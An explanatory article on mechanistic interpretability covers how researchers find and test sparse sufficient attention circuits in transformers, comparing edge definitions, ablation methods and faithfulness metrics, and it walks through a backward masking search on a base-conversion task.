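# Finding sparse sufficient circuits in transformer attention

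## What is an attention circuit, and when is it sufficient?

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most of its computation happens separately at each token. Only attention moves information between tokens, and on a given task, a small part of the information it moves may be enough to produce the answer.

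Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct what a trained network computes, search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal links (its edges) proposed to carry out a given behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives, to a stated degree, after the researcher removes every other candidate edge. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) manually traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Later work has tried to automate the tracing.

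### How information moves from token to token

A competent reader completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small splits the prompt into 14 tokens, or 15 with the start-of-text marker that researchers commonly add in front.

Each token enters the model as a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, which encodes the token and its position. The model passes these vectors through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Heads and MLPs read the vectors and add their results to them rather than overwriting them, so at any depth a vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier parts have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream,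 as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A token's stream is the sequence of states at its position across the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

An MLP sees one position at a time. The MLPs at the final "to" therefore have no access to "Mary" unless a head has brought something over. A head does this with four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the state at the position that receives the information and $x_j$ for the state at a position it can read from, which in GPT-2 must be the same position or an earlier one ($j \le i$). The head computes a query, a key and a value,

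$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j,$$

and from the match between query and key it computes an attention weight,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for one receiving position are positive and add up to 1. Finally the head adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and values settle what gets carried.

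In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head number, counted from zero) do most of the last step on prompts of this kind. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on the name that should come next, and they copy the name they attend to. Earlier in the model, some heads at the second "John" read from the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Other heads, acting at the final "to", read that signal and change the queries of the three copying heads so that they attend less to "John".

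### Token edges and component edges

In the literature, "edge" refers to two different objects, and circuit sizes and scores are hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

An attention circuit, in the strict sense, is a circuit made of token edges. A token edge is the link by which one token position reads from itself or an earlier position in a given layer and head. It corresponds to a single attention weight $A_{ij}$. For example, the link by which the final "to" reads from "Mary" in head 9.9 is one token edge. This prompt has 15 tokens, which form 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 pairs of positions, including self-links, so GPT-2 Small has 12 × 12 × 120 = 17,280 token edges on it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) instead cuts the link between two positions for all heads of a layer at once, which gives only 1,440 edges for the same prompt.

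A component edge is the link from the output of one model part to the input of a later part. It exists because the stream is a sum: one can split what a head or MLP reads into the separate contributions of everything upstream, then keep some contributions and replace others. The best-known graph of this kind belongs to ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a search algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It gives each head three separate inputs, for query, key and value. The total for GPT-2 Small then follows by arithmetic:

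| Links into | Count |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs of the 144 heads, from the embedding and all parts in earlier layers | 31,320 |
| The 12 MLPs, from the embedding, earlier layers and the heads of the same layer | 1,014 |
| The model's final output, from the embedding and all 156 heads and MLPs | 157 |
| Each head's output, from its own query, key and value | 432 |
| **Total** | **32,923** |

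The number of component edges does not depend on prompt length, because the graph pools each link over all positions. The number of token edges grows with the square of the prompt length, and they outnumber component edges in prompts of 21 or more tokens.

A circuit of token edges does not translate into a circuit of links between components, or vice versa. The heads that pick up the repeat signal from the second "John" alter the query of the copying heads. Both sets of heads act at the final "to", so this link runs within a single stream and corresponds to no token edge. Conversely, the token edge from "Mary" to the final "to" in head 9.9 has no counterpart in ACDC's graph, which has one value link for the whole head. Keeping that link lets the head read from any position. Keeping every token edge of every head in a component circuit does not reproduce that circuit either, because those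 edges would carry everything accumulated in the source's stream, including contributions that the component circuit had cut. A token-edge circuit shows which positions need to read from which, but not which earlier component wrote what they read. It also leaves the MLPs intact at every position.

Pooling across positions causes a measurable loss. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that on one of their tasks a head does different jobs at two positions, and that their graph cannot separate them; they pooled to save computing time. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, examined importance scores for edges between components in GPT-2 Small. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero when its scores are added up. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between a ranking that allowed this cancellation and one that did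 not, compared with 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different samples of prompts. Their remedy is a graph with a copy of every component at every position, plus the attention links across positions. For a 15-token prompt, this graph has more than half a million edges, which partly explains why most authors settle for one kind.

### The search problem

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the task for component edges, and the same statement works for token edges. Let $G$ be the set of all candidate edges and $C$ the circuit. Then the aim is

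$$\min_{C \subseteq G} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x}) \sim \mathcal{T}} \Big[ D\big(p_G(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the task $\mathcal{T}$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a corrupted version of it, such as the same sentence with other names. The full model's prediction is $p_G$. The circuit's prediction $p_C$ comes from a run in which every edge outside $C$ carries its value from the corrupted prompt. This is one of several ways to remove an edge. $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree exactly. The left side of the constraint is the sparsity, the share of candidate edges left out, and $c$ is its required level. For example, one ACDC circuit in GPT-2 Small has 68 edges, a sparsity of 99.8%.

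Without the constraint on circuit size, the full model would solve the problem perfectly and explain nothing. Alternatively, one can fix an acceptable divergence and look for the smallest circuit that stays within it.

Each edge is either in the circuit or out, so $n$ edges give $2^n$ possible circuits. For the 17,280 token edges in the example, that number has 5,202 digits. Fixing the circuit's size in advance hardly helps, because there are more than $10^{210}$ ways to choose 68 edges out of 32,923, and testing each one requires running the model on a set of prompts. The problem is worse in larger models such as CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model in which Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million component edges.

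Finding a sufficient circuit is hard because the contribution of each edge depends on which other edges are present. Attention weights must sum to 1, MLPs are nonlinear, and Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the name only when the regular copying heads are removed. If each edge instead contributed a fixed amount to the output, one could score the edges separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, even with a large number of candidate circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact algorithm is known or expected. Every practical method for a language model is therefore a heuristic, and two methods run on the same task can return different circuits even when neither contains a mistake.

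### The standard tasks

Most methods have shown their worth on the same few behaviours, chosen because the right answer is short and easy to score.

- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** is the "Mary and John" task above. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' 100,000 examples. The task is still in use: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model in its own run.
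- **Greater-Than** comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32.
- **Induction** is copying from earlier in the text, as when "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" calls for "ley". Conmy and colleagues tested it on a two-layer model without MLPs, whose graph has only 305 component edges.
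- **Docstring** asks a four-layer model, also without MLPs, to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, in the order in which the function's first line lists them.

All four tasks are narrow, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards. A method that succeeds on these tasks is worth trying elsewhere, but its success is weak evidence about how well it would work on behaviour with no clean template.

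### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, minimum

This invented example has only three edges, so we can test every subset. Information about "Mary" can reach the final "to" by two routes. In the direct route, "to" reads from "Mary" (edge *a*). In the relay, "drink" reads from "Mary" in an early layer (edge *b*), and "to" reads from "drink" in a later one (edge *c*). Either route is enough for the model to answer "Mary", so the behaviour survives whenever *a* is present or *b* and *c* are both present.

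| Edges | Sufficient: behaviour survives with only these | Necessary: behaviour fails when these alone are removed | Minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *b* | no | no | – | – |
| *c* | no | no | – | – |
| *a, b* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *a, c* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *b, c* | yes | no | yes | no |
| *a, b, c* | yes | yes | no | no |

A sufficient circuit is minimal if removing any one of its edges makes it insufficient. Both *a* and the pair *b, c* are minimal, but only *a* is minimum, meaning the smallest sufficient circuit. An algorithm that discarded *a* early would end at *b, c*, and removing one more edge would not reveal that a smaller sufficient circuit existed.

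As the necessity column shows, neither of the two minimal circuits is necessary, because the full model can still produce the answer through one when the other is removed. Every necessary set in this example includes an edge that sufficiency does not require. A set can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the example is changed so that the behaviour needs *a* together with either *b* or *c*, removing *a* stops the behaviour, but *a* alone cannot produce it. A researcher who wants both properties therefore has to test for both. This matters in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads compensate when the regular copying heads are knocked out, so the knockout understates what the regular heads do in normal operation. Wang and colleagues accordingly asked for circuits to be complete as well as faithful, meaning that they include everything the model uses for the task. In the original example,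 *a* alone is not complete, and their own 26-head circuit also failed the hardest of their tests.

Researchers use "necessary" in different ways. Adolfi and colleagues reserve it for units that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit. No edge in the table meets that condition, because the minimal sufficient circuits, *a* and *b, c*, share no edges. In the rewired version, *a* meets it.

Minimality also comes in degrees. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network whose parts combine by exclusive-or, so that two identical contributions cancel. One of its circuits has a part that computes the right answer and two other parts that cancel each other. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, but removing the cancelling pair together leaves it right. They call a circuit locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, as here,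 and subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, of any size, breaks it. Something similar could happen in a language model. GPT-2 Small has heads that push the output away from the correct name, and a search that removes one edge at a time might keep both a harmful edge and the edge that offsets it.

In real circuits, sufficiency is less clear-cut than the table's "yes", since behaviour usually degrades before it disappears. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the hand-found circuit favours the right name by 3.24 logits, against 4.11 for the full model. Darade and Thorat trained three small transformers to pick out a requested digit of a number written in another base. The circuits they found kept on average 20.25% of the candidate token edges, counted per layer, and answered 93.40% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 99.83% for the full models. They call the result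 a sparse sufficient circuit and state that their search does not show it to be minimal or unique. Whether a circuit with a six-point drop still counts as sufficient depends on the chosen threshold, and a stricter threshold would generally require a larger circuit.

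## How is an attention edge removed, and how is what remains tested?

A circuit's accuracy depends partly on how the researcher removes everything outside it. Darade and Thorat cut a token edge by setting its attention score to $-10^9$ just before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this technique as attention knockout, using a score of minus infinity. Either score reduces the edge's weight to zero but also changes the weight of every other edge into the same position.

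### Masking a score or zeroing a weight

Suppose a head at one position reads from three positions with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Masking the first score before the softmax removes the first weight and divides the other two by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the weights become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other two unchanged, so the weights become 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4.

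Masking and zeroing change the head's output differently. Let $a$ be the weight of the edge, $v$ the value it carries and $m$ the weighted average of the other values. Before the output matrix, the intact head produces $av + (1-a)m$. Masking turns this into $m$, a change of $a(m - v)$. Zeroing turns it into $(1-a)m$, a change of $-av$. If the value at the first position equals $m$, masking has no effect however large the weight, while zeroing shrinks the output by 60%. Masking therefore measures what a position supplies beyond what the head could get from the other positions. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining the output of vision-language models, uses the same algebra to estimate the effect of a knockout without running it. It compares each position's value with the head's weighted average and divides by one minus the blocked weight.

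The redistribution matters most when a researcher removes nearly all the edges. If only the third edge remains, masking raises its weight from 0.1 to 1, so it carries ten times what it carried in the intact model, while zeroing leaves its weight at 0.1. Masking also needs at least one open edge, because the softmax weights must sum to 1. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes an ablation that blocks every position except the first token and the current one, a choice meant to keep the model working in a reasonable range.

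Published descriptions often fail to distinguish masking an attention score from zeroing an attention weight. Geva and colleagues describe "zeroing-out" attention edges, although their formula masks the score. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes their method as zeroing attention weights. Readers can tell which operation a researcher used only from the formula or the code.

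### Replacing what an edge carries

Other interventions replace the edge's contribution with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Geva and colleagues applied this to whole sublayers, removing every update that either attention or the MLPs made to one position over ten consecutive layers. For a single token edge, zero ablation is the same as setting the attention weight to zero after the softmax.

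Mean ablation replaces an edge's contribution with its average over a set of reference prompts, which preserves what those prompts share and deletes what varies between them. Interchange ablation replaces it with the edge's contribution from one corrupted prompt, as in the search problem above.

A narrower intervention replaces only the keys and values that one position reads. Darade and Thorat computed the key and value at one token on a donor prompt and supplied them only to the output positions. Every other position still read the originals, and the residual stream at the source token did not change. The new key produces a new score, so the softmax recalculates all the weights. This shows what information the route carries, because the model's answer can move towards the donor's rather than only get worse.

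In the three-position example, with a prime for quantities from another prompt, the interventions on the first edge give:

| Intervention | Head's output before the output matrix |
|---|---|
| None | $0.6v_1 + 0.3v_2 + 0.1v_3$ |
| Mask the score before softmax | $0.75v_2 + 0.25v_3$ |
| Zero the weight, or zero ablation of the edge | $0.3v_2 + 0.1v_3$ |
| Mean ablation | $\overline{a_1v_1} + 0.3v_2 + 0.1v_3$ |
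| Interchange ablation | $a_1'v_1' + 0.3v_2 + 0.1v_3$ |
| Replace key and value | $\alpha_1v_1' + \alpha_2v_2 + \alpha_3v_3$, with new weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1 |

### Unnatural states and the price of a contrast

Training fits the later layers to the residual streams that the earlier layers normally produce. Removing an edge can create a stream unlike any of these, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Replacing a head's output with zero can cause this if the head never outputs anything close to zero. Replacing it with an average can too, because a vector halfway between "Mary" and "John" may represent neither name.

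Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that a replacement does. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives it conflicting signals that did not occur in training.

Interchange ablation is meant to avoid unnatural states by using only values that the model computes on a real prompt. Conmy and colleagues mention this advantage, but say they chose the method because more interpretability projects had used it. Interchange ablation does not rule out spoofing, because a cut edge may carry "Gary" from the corrupted sentence instead of "Mary". The combination of clean and corrupted values can also be unnatural, even though each value comes from a real prompt.

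It also requires a corrupted partner for every prompt, usually one with the same tokens except at a few positions. For IOI, the partner has three unrelated names. For Greater-Than, its first year ends in 01, so nearly any two-digit completion is valid. Li and Janson point out that such pairs are hard or impossible to construct for some behaviours, especially general ones, and that each new task needs human judgement. The replacement also depends on the prompt, so it can leak information that helps the model answer.

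The choice of contrast also determines what counts as part of the behaviour. Swapping names preserves whatever makes the model predict a name next, so a circuit found this way need not include that mechanism. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny model compiled from a known program. One of the model's edges carries only token positions, which are identical in the clean and corrupted prompts, so the edge is dispensable under interchange ablation but essential under zero ablation. This explains why ACDC seemed to fail on compiled models when it used a different ablation from the one that defined the reference circuit.

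### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own answer is to search for the least harmful constant. To ablate a component $A$ of a model $M$, they replace its value on every prompt with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance from the intact model's output. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. Since $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random choice among constants cannot beat the best constant.

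For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 Small on IOI, the increase in loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase from zero ablation and 33.0% of the increase from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under zero and mean ablation to spoofing. Circuits of 1,000 component edges came 32% closer to the full model under optimal ablation than the best circuits of that size did under interchange ablation, and 62% closer than they did under mean ablation.

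Their comparison with hand-found circuits is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Under mean or interchange ablation, an automated search found smaller IOI circuits whose divergence from the full model was 84–85% lower than the hand-found circuit's, which would make the manual work look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a divergence only 29% lower.

One drawback of optimal ablation is that the best constants depend on which edges remain. Refitting them for every candidate circuit takes too much compute for a search like ACDC's, which tries edges one at a time, but learned masks can fit the constants alongside the mask. Another drawback is that the constants can carry information about the task. A constant fitted to IOI prompts cannot reveal which name is correct, but it can encode what all the prompts have in common, including that a name comes next.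 A low divergence then shows how well the circuit performs when the constants supply that information.

### Measuring the match

Four measures dominate. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens,

$$D(p_G \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_y p_G(y) \ln \frac{p_G(y)}{p_C(y)},$$

with $p_G$ from the full model and $p_C$ from the circuit. Logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's gives the share recovered. Exact-answer accuracy counts how often the output is right, and for Darade and Thorat's two-digit answers both digits had to be.

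An invented prompt with three possible next tokens shows how far these can disagree:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference, Mary − John | Share recovered | KL divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.64 | 100% | 0 | right |
| Circuit A | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.64 | 100% | 0.90 | wrong |
| Circuit B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 5% | 0.29 | right |

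Circuit A perfectly preserves the preference for Mary over John but no longer predicts a name. Circuit B gives the right answer but retains almost none of the original preference.

Similar disagreements occur in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five open Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. For the smallest model, the circuit used to set the search threshold had a KL divergence of 0.24, and the model's circuits answered 42% of prompts correctly on average. For the largest, the figures were 0.50 and 88%. The smallest model often answers incorrectly even with no edges removed, and a circuit that reproduces its mistakes gets a lower KL divergence.

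Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, which needs no labelled answers and cannot fall below zero. Logit difference can be too high or too low. In one early version of ACDC, it varied between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run, so the same edge could look useful or harmful depending on when the search reached it.

Shares need a baseline as well. A model choosing between two names is right half the time with no relevant information. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness as

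$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $m$ is any score, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If the fully ablated model scores 50%, the circuit 75% and the full model 100%, faithfulness is 0.5.

### Keeping only the circuit, or knocking it out

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by keeping only its edges (a kept-only test), and whether it is necessary by removing them (a knockout test). A knockout test cannot establish sufficiency because it doesn't show whether the circuit can produce the answer on its own.

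In their main experiment, a knockout, Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in a window of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five layers in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. This shows that the model depends on information passing along those edges, but not that they could deliver the answer with all the others removed.

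A knockout can also hurt performance for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits of heads and MLPs on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for circuits found by one method and 5.4 for circuits found by another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs, which seem necessary for everything the models do.

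When Bayat Makou and colleagues knocked out each of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and below 0.5% for the rest. Keeping only the circuit preserved at least 80% of the full model's accuracy for every circuit from the four larger models, and each circuit beat 100 random sets of the same number of edges. These last two results are the evidence for sufficiency, and they would still support it even if backup routes had made the knockouts harmless.

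A restoration test can also be mistaken for a test of sufficiency. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, puts clean values back into selected parts and checks whether the right answer returns. This can succeed even when the restored parts are only a cross-section of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a toy network that recognises "Nobel Peace". A head fetches "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the behaviour, because that output already reflects both words. A kept-only test requires clean paths from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Miller and colleagues add that clean information from the restored parts can travel onwards through edges outside the circuit.

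### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any ablation: how finely to divide the model; whether to cut components, edges or whole paths; what to replace them with; at which token positions; whether to destroy or restore the signal; and whether to intervene inside or outside the circuit. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

The hand-found IOI circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of heads with means, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues cut edges at those positions instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. This is troubling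 because cutting edges at specific positions matches the original hypothesis most closely. Ablating at all positions lowered the score, and interchange ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations fell below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

The score also depends on whether the ratio of circuit to full model is taken before or after averaging over prompts. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 500%, is 288%. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the full model's logit difference, so a good average can hide a circuit that fails on many individual prompts.

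Later work has found the same problem in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits found with interchange ablation in models given extra training to concentrate each behaviour in few edges. When tested with mean ablation instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that mean ablation reduced average accuracy to between 14% and 68%, and that zero ablation left the three largest models near chance.

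Bayat Makou and colleagues also identify a looser form of the kept-only test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. They consider this form standard practice. They applied it to the edges that ACDC had selected under all five of their word-frequency conditions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the selected edges. In the largest model, the looser test made a set of edges look nearly faithful even though the set was almost useless by itself.

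Some results hold across ablation methods. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that make a model answer one too high after examples of off-by-one addition. Ablating them with zeros, means or values tailored to each prompt always brought accuracy to 0% on the off-by-one task and 100% on ordinary addition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that its ranking of backup heads in GPT-2 Small holds under four kinds of replacement.

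These stable results come from knockouts, which leave most of the model running normally. A kept-only test of a sparse circuit replaces nearly everything, so later layers receive mostly replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* gives the same explanation, noting that sensitivity seems to grow with the number of ablated edges and that the ordinary circuits that held up under a different ablation rule generally kept most of the graph. Direct tests of sufficiency are thus the most sensitive to the choice of ablation.

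*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation because a stricter test, which resamples activations from other prompts, proved much harder to satisfy. It also uses a knockout to check that removing the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance. The knockout guards against a circuit that passes only because the mean activations happen to help, but a circuit that passes both tests could still fail under resampling.

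## How does backward search by masking attention work?

A backward search starts at the positions that produce the answer and finds which earlier positions they need to read from. It then repeats this for each of those positions until it reaches positions that need nothing from further back. Darade and Thorat ran such a search on their base-digit transformers, which are small enough for a reader to follow the whole search. The task also has a known formula, which suggests what a circuit for it might compute.

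### The task and its streams

The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D. It must report the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. 255 has no third digit in base 16, so the answer for D = 2 is 00. N ranges from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The model writes every answer as two decimal digits.

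The formula suggests a calculation in stages, which are computing $B^D$, dividing N by it, dropping the fraction and taking the remainder. A model that worked this way might combine N, B and D at some position in the question and pass the result to the output. A search over attention can show whether the model does this.

The three networks differ only in their random seeds, and each has 10 layers with 12 heads per layer. In training, the three fields appeared in all six orders, so the networks had to rely on the letters that label the fields. The analyses used the order N, B, D. Each test number and each test base appeared in training, but never together.

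A question takes ten tokens: the label N and three digits, the label B and two digits, the label D and one digit, and an output marker. The stream at the marker, O[0], predicts the first digit of the answer. The model appends that digit, and the stream at its position, O[1], predicts the second. Each of the 11 streams can read from every earlier one, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. Darade and Thorat call such a pair a relation, and they call a relation at one layer a layer-edge.

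### The algorithm

1. Take O[0] and O[1] as the first destinations.
2. For each destination, list all earlier streams as candidate sources. A stream's link to itself is not a candidate and always stays open.
3. For each candidate, mask its link to the destination at layer 0, then at layers 0–1, then at layers 0–2, and so on, leaving the rest of the model intact. For a destination inside the question, go no further than the deepest layer at which the circuit reads from that destination.
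4. After each extension, let the model generate both answer digits for every validation question, and record how far exact-answer accuracy has dropped.
5. Keep the relation if the first drop exceeds 2 percentage points. A later extension counts only if it lowers accuracy by more than 20% of that first drop. Stop after two extensions in a row fail to count. The relation keeps every layer from 0 up to the last extension that counted.
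6. Make each kept source a new destination and go back to step 2.
7. When no destinations remain, take the union of all the kept layer-edges. This is the circuit.
8. Run the kept-only test: mask all the other candidate layer-edges at once and measure accuracy on test questions that the search did not use.

The search masks attention across ranges of layers because a destination can often get the same information from the same source at another layer. Geva and colleagues saw this in GPT-2. When they blocked attention at one layer from the last position to the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", the prediction hardly changed. Blocking it across a window of nine layers substantially lowered the prediction's probability.

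Information can still pass through a third position when a range is masked. The search also tests each relation in an otherwise intact model, so it can miss two routes when either can compensate for the loss of the other, as can other one-at-a-time tests. The kept-only test in step 8 is therefore essential, because it is the only step that removes all the rejected links together.

### Tracing the search by hand

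Darade and Thorat report accuracy after masking the reads from D's digit to both outputs, averaged over the three networks:

| Layers masked | Exact-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |

These figures come from test questions with both outputs masked together, whereas the search masks one output at a time on validation questions. They still illustrate the retention rule.

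For the relation from the outputs to D's digit, masking layer 0 has no effect. Also masking layer 1 lowers accuracy by 26.75 points, more than the 2 required for an extension to count. Each later extension must then lower accuracy by more than 5.35 points, which is 20% of 26.75. Adding layer 2 to the mask lowers it by 17.23 points, so the relation keeps at least layers 0–2. Masking all the remaining layers lowers accuracy by another 23.79 points, so at most four more extensions can count unless accuracy rises at some step.

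All three circuits contain the links from D's digit to the outputs, even though masking layer 0 had no effect. The "first drop" must therefore mean the first drop that appears, not the drop at layer 0. The published rule does not specify how long a scan continues without a drop. A scan that stops after two extensions without effect will miss any link that the model uses only from layer 2 onwards.

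**From D's digit to its label.** The search next treats D's digit as a destination, with eight candidate sources: the four streams of the N field, the three of the B field and the label D. It keeps only the label, because masking any one of the other seven links did too little damage to meet the rule. For example, the model can answer nearly as well when D's digit cannot read directly from the last digit of N.

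Working backwards from D's label, the search tests seven candidates and keeps none of them, so this branch of the circuit is complete. D's label feeds D's digit, which feeds both outputs.

The branch for B has one more link. The ones digit of B reads from both the label B and the tens digit, and passes information to the outputs. This makes sense because the ones digit alone cannot distinguish base 6 from base 16.

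### The circuit and its accuracy

The full result is short enough to list:

| Destination | Candidates | Sources kept | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| O[1] | 10 | the three digits of N, ones digit of B, digit of D, O[0] | 10 |
| O[0] | 9 | the three digits of N, ones digit of B, digit of D; in two networks also the tens digit of B | 9 |
| Digit of D | 8 | label D | 16 |
| Label D | 7 | none | 7 |
| Ones digit of B | 6 | label B, tens digit of B | 12 |
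| Tens digit of B | 5 | label B | 10 |
| Label B | 4 | none | 8 |
| The three digits of N | 1 + 2 + 3 | label N, for two of the three digits | 12 |
| **Total** | **55** | **17 in every network, 18 in two** | **84** |

With only these links open, the networks answered 93.40% of test questions correctly on average, ranging from 90.83% to 97.68%. A network that cannot read D's digit at the outputs still gets 32.06%, so guessing from N and B alone accounts for only about a third of the score.

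Darade and Thorat report that the circuits kept 28.33% of candidate relations and 20.25% of candidate layer-edges. The first figure matches an average of 24 out of 84 for two networks and 22 out of 79 for the third, whereas 17 or 18 relations out of 55 would be 31% or 33%. The denominators of 84 and 79 arise if the search scans a destination again for each kept stream that reads from it, as in the last column of the table. For example, both outputs read from D's digit, so its eight candidates count twice. In the third network, O[0] does not read from the tens digit of B, which removes five scans.

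The choice of relations was stable. Two networks had identical sets, and the third lacked only the relation from the tens digit of B to O[0]. Darade and Thorat also reran the search with first-drop thresholds of 1, 2 and 5 points and later-drop fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, for 27 runs across the three networks. On average, the resulting sets overlapped by 92.77% with the 17 shared relations, and 21 of the 27 contained all 17. These comparisons do not test whether each of the 27 circuits is sufficient.

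N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes. The shared circuit has no links between fields before the output. Across the 27 runs, the only such link was from label N to label B. It appeared in three runs, all from one network at the loosest first-drop threshold.

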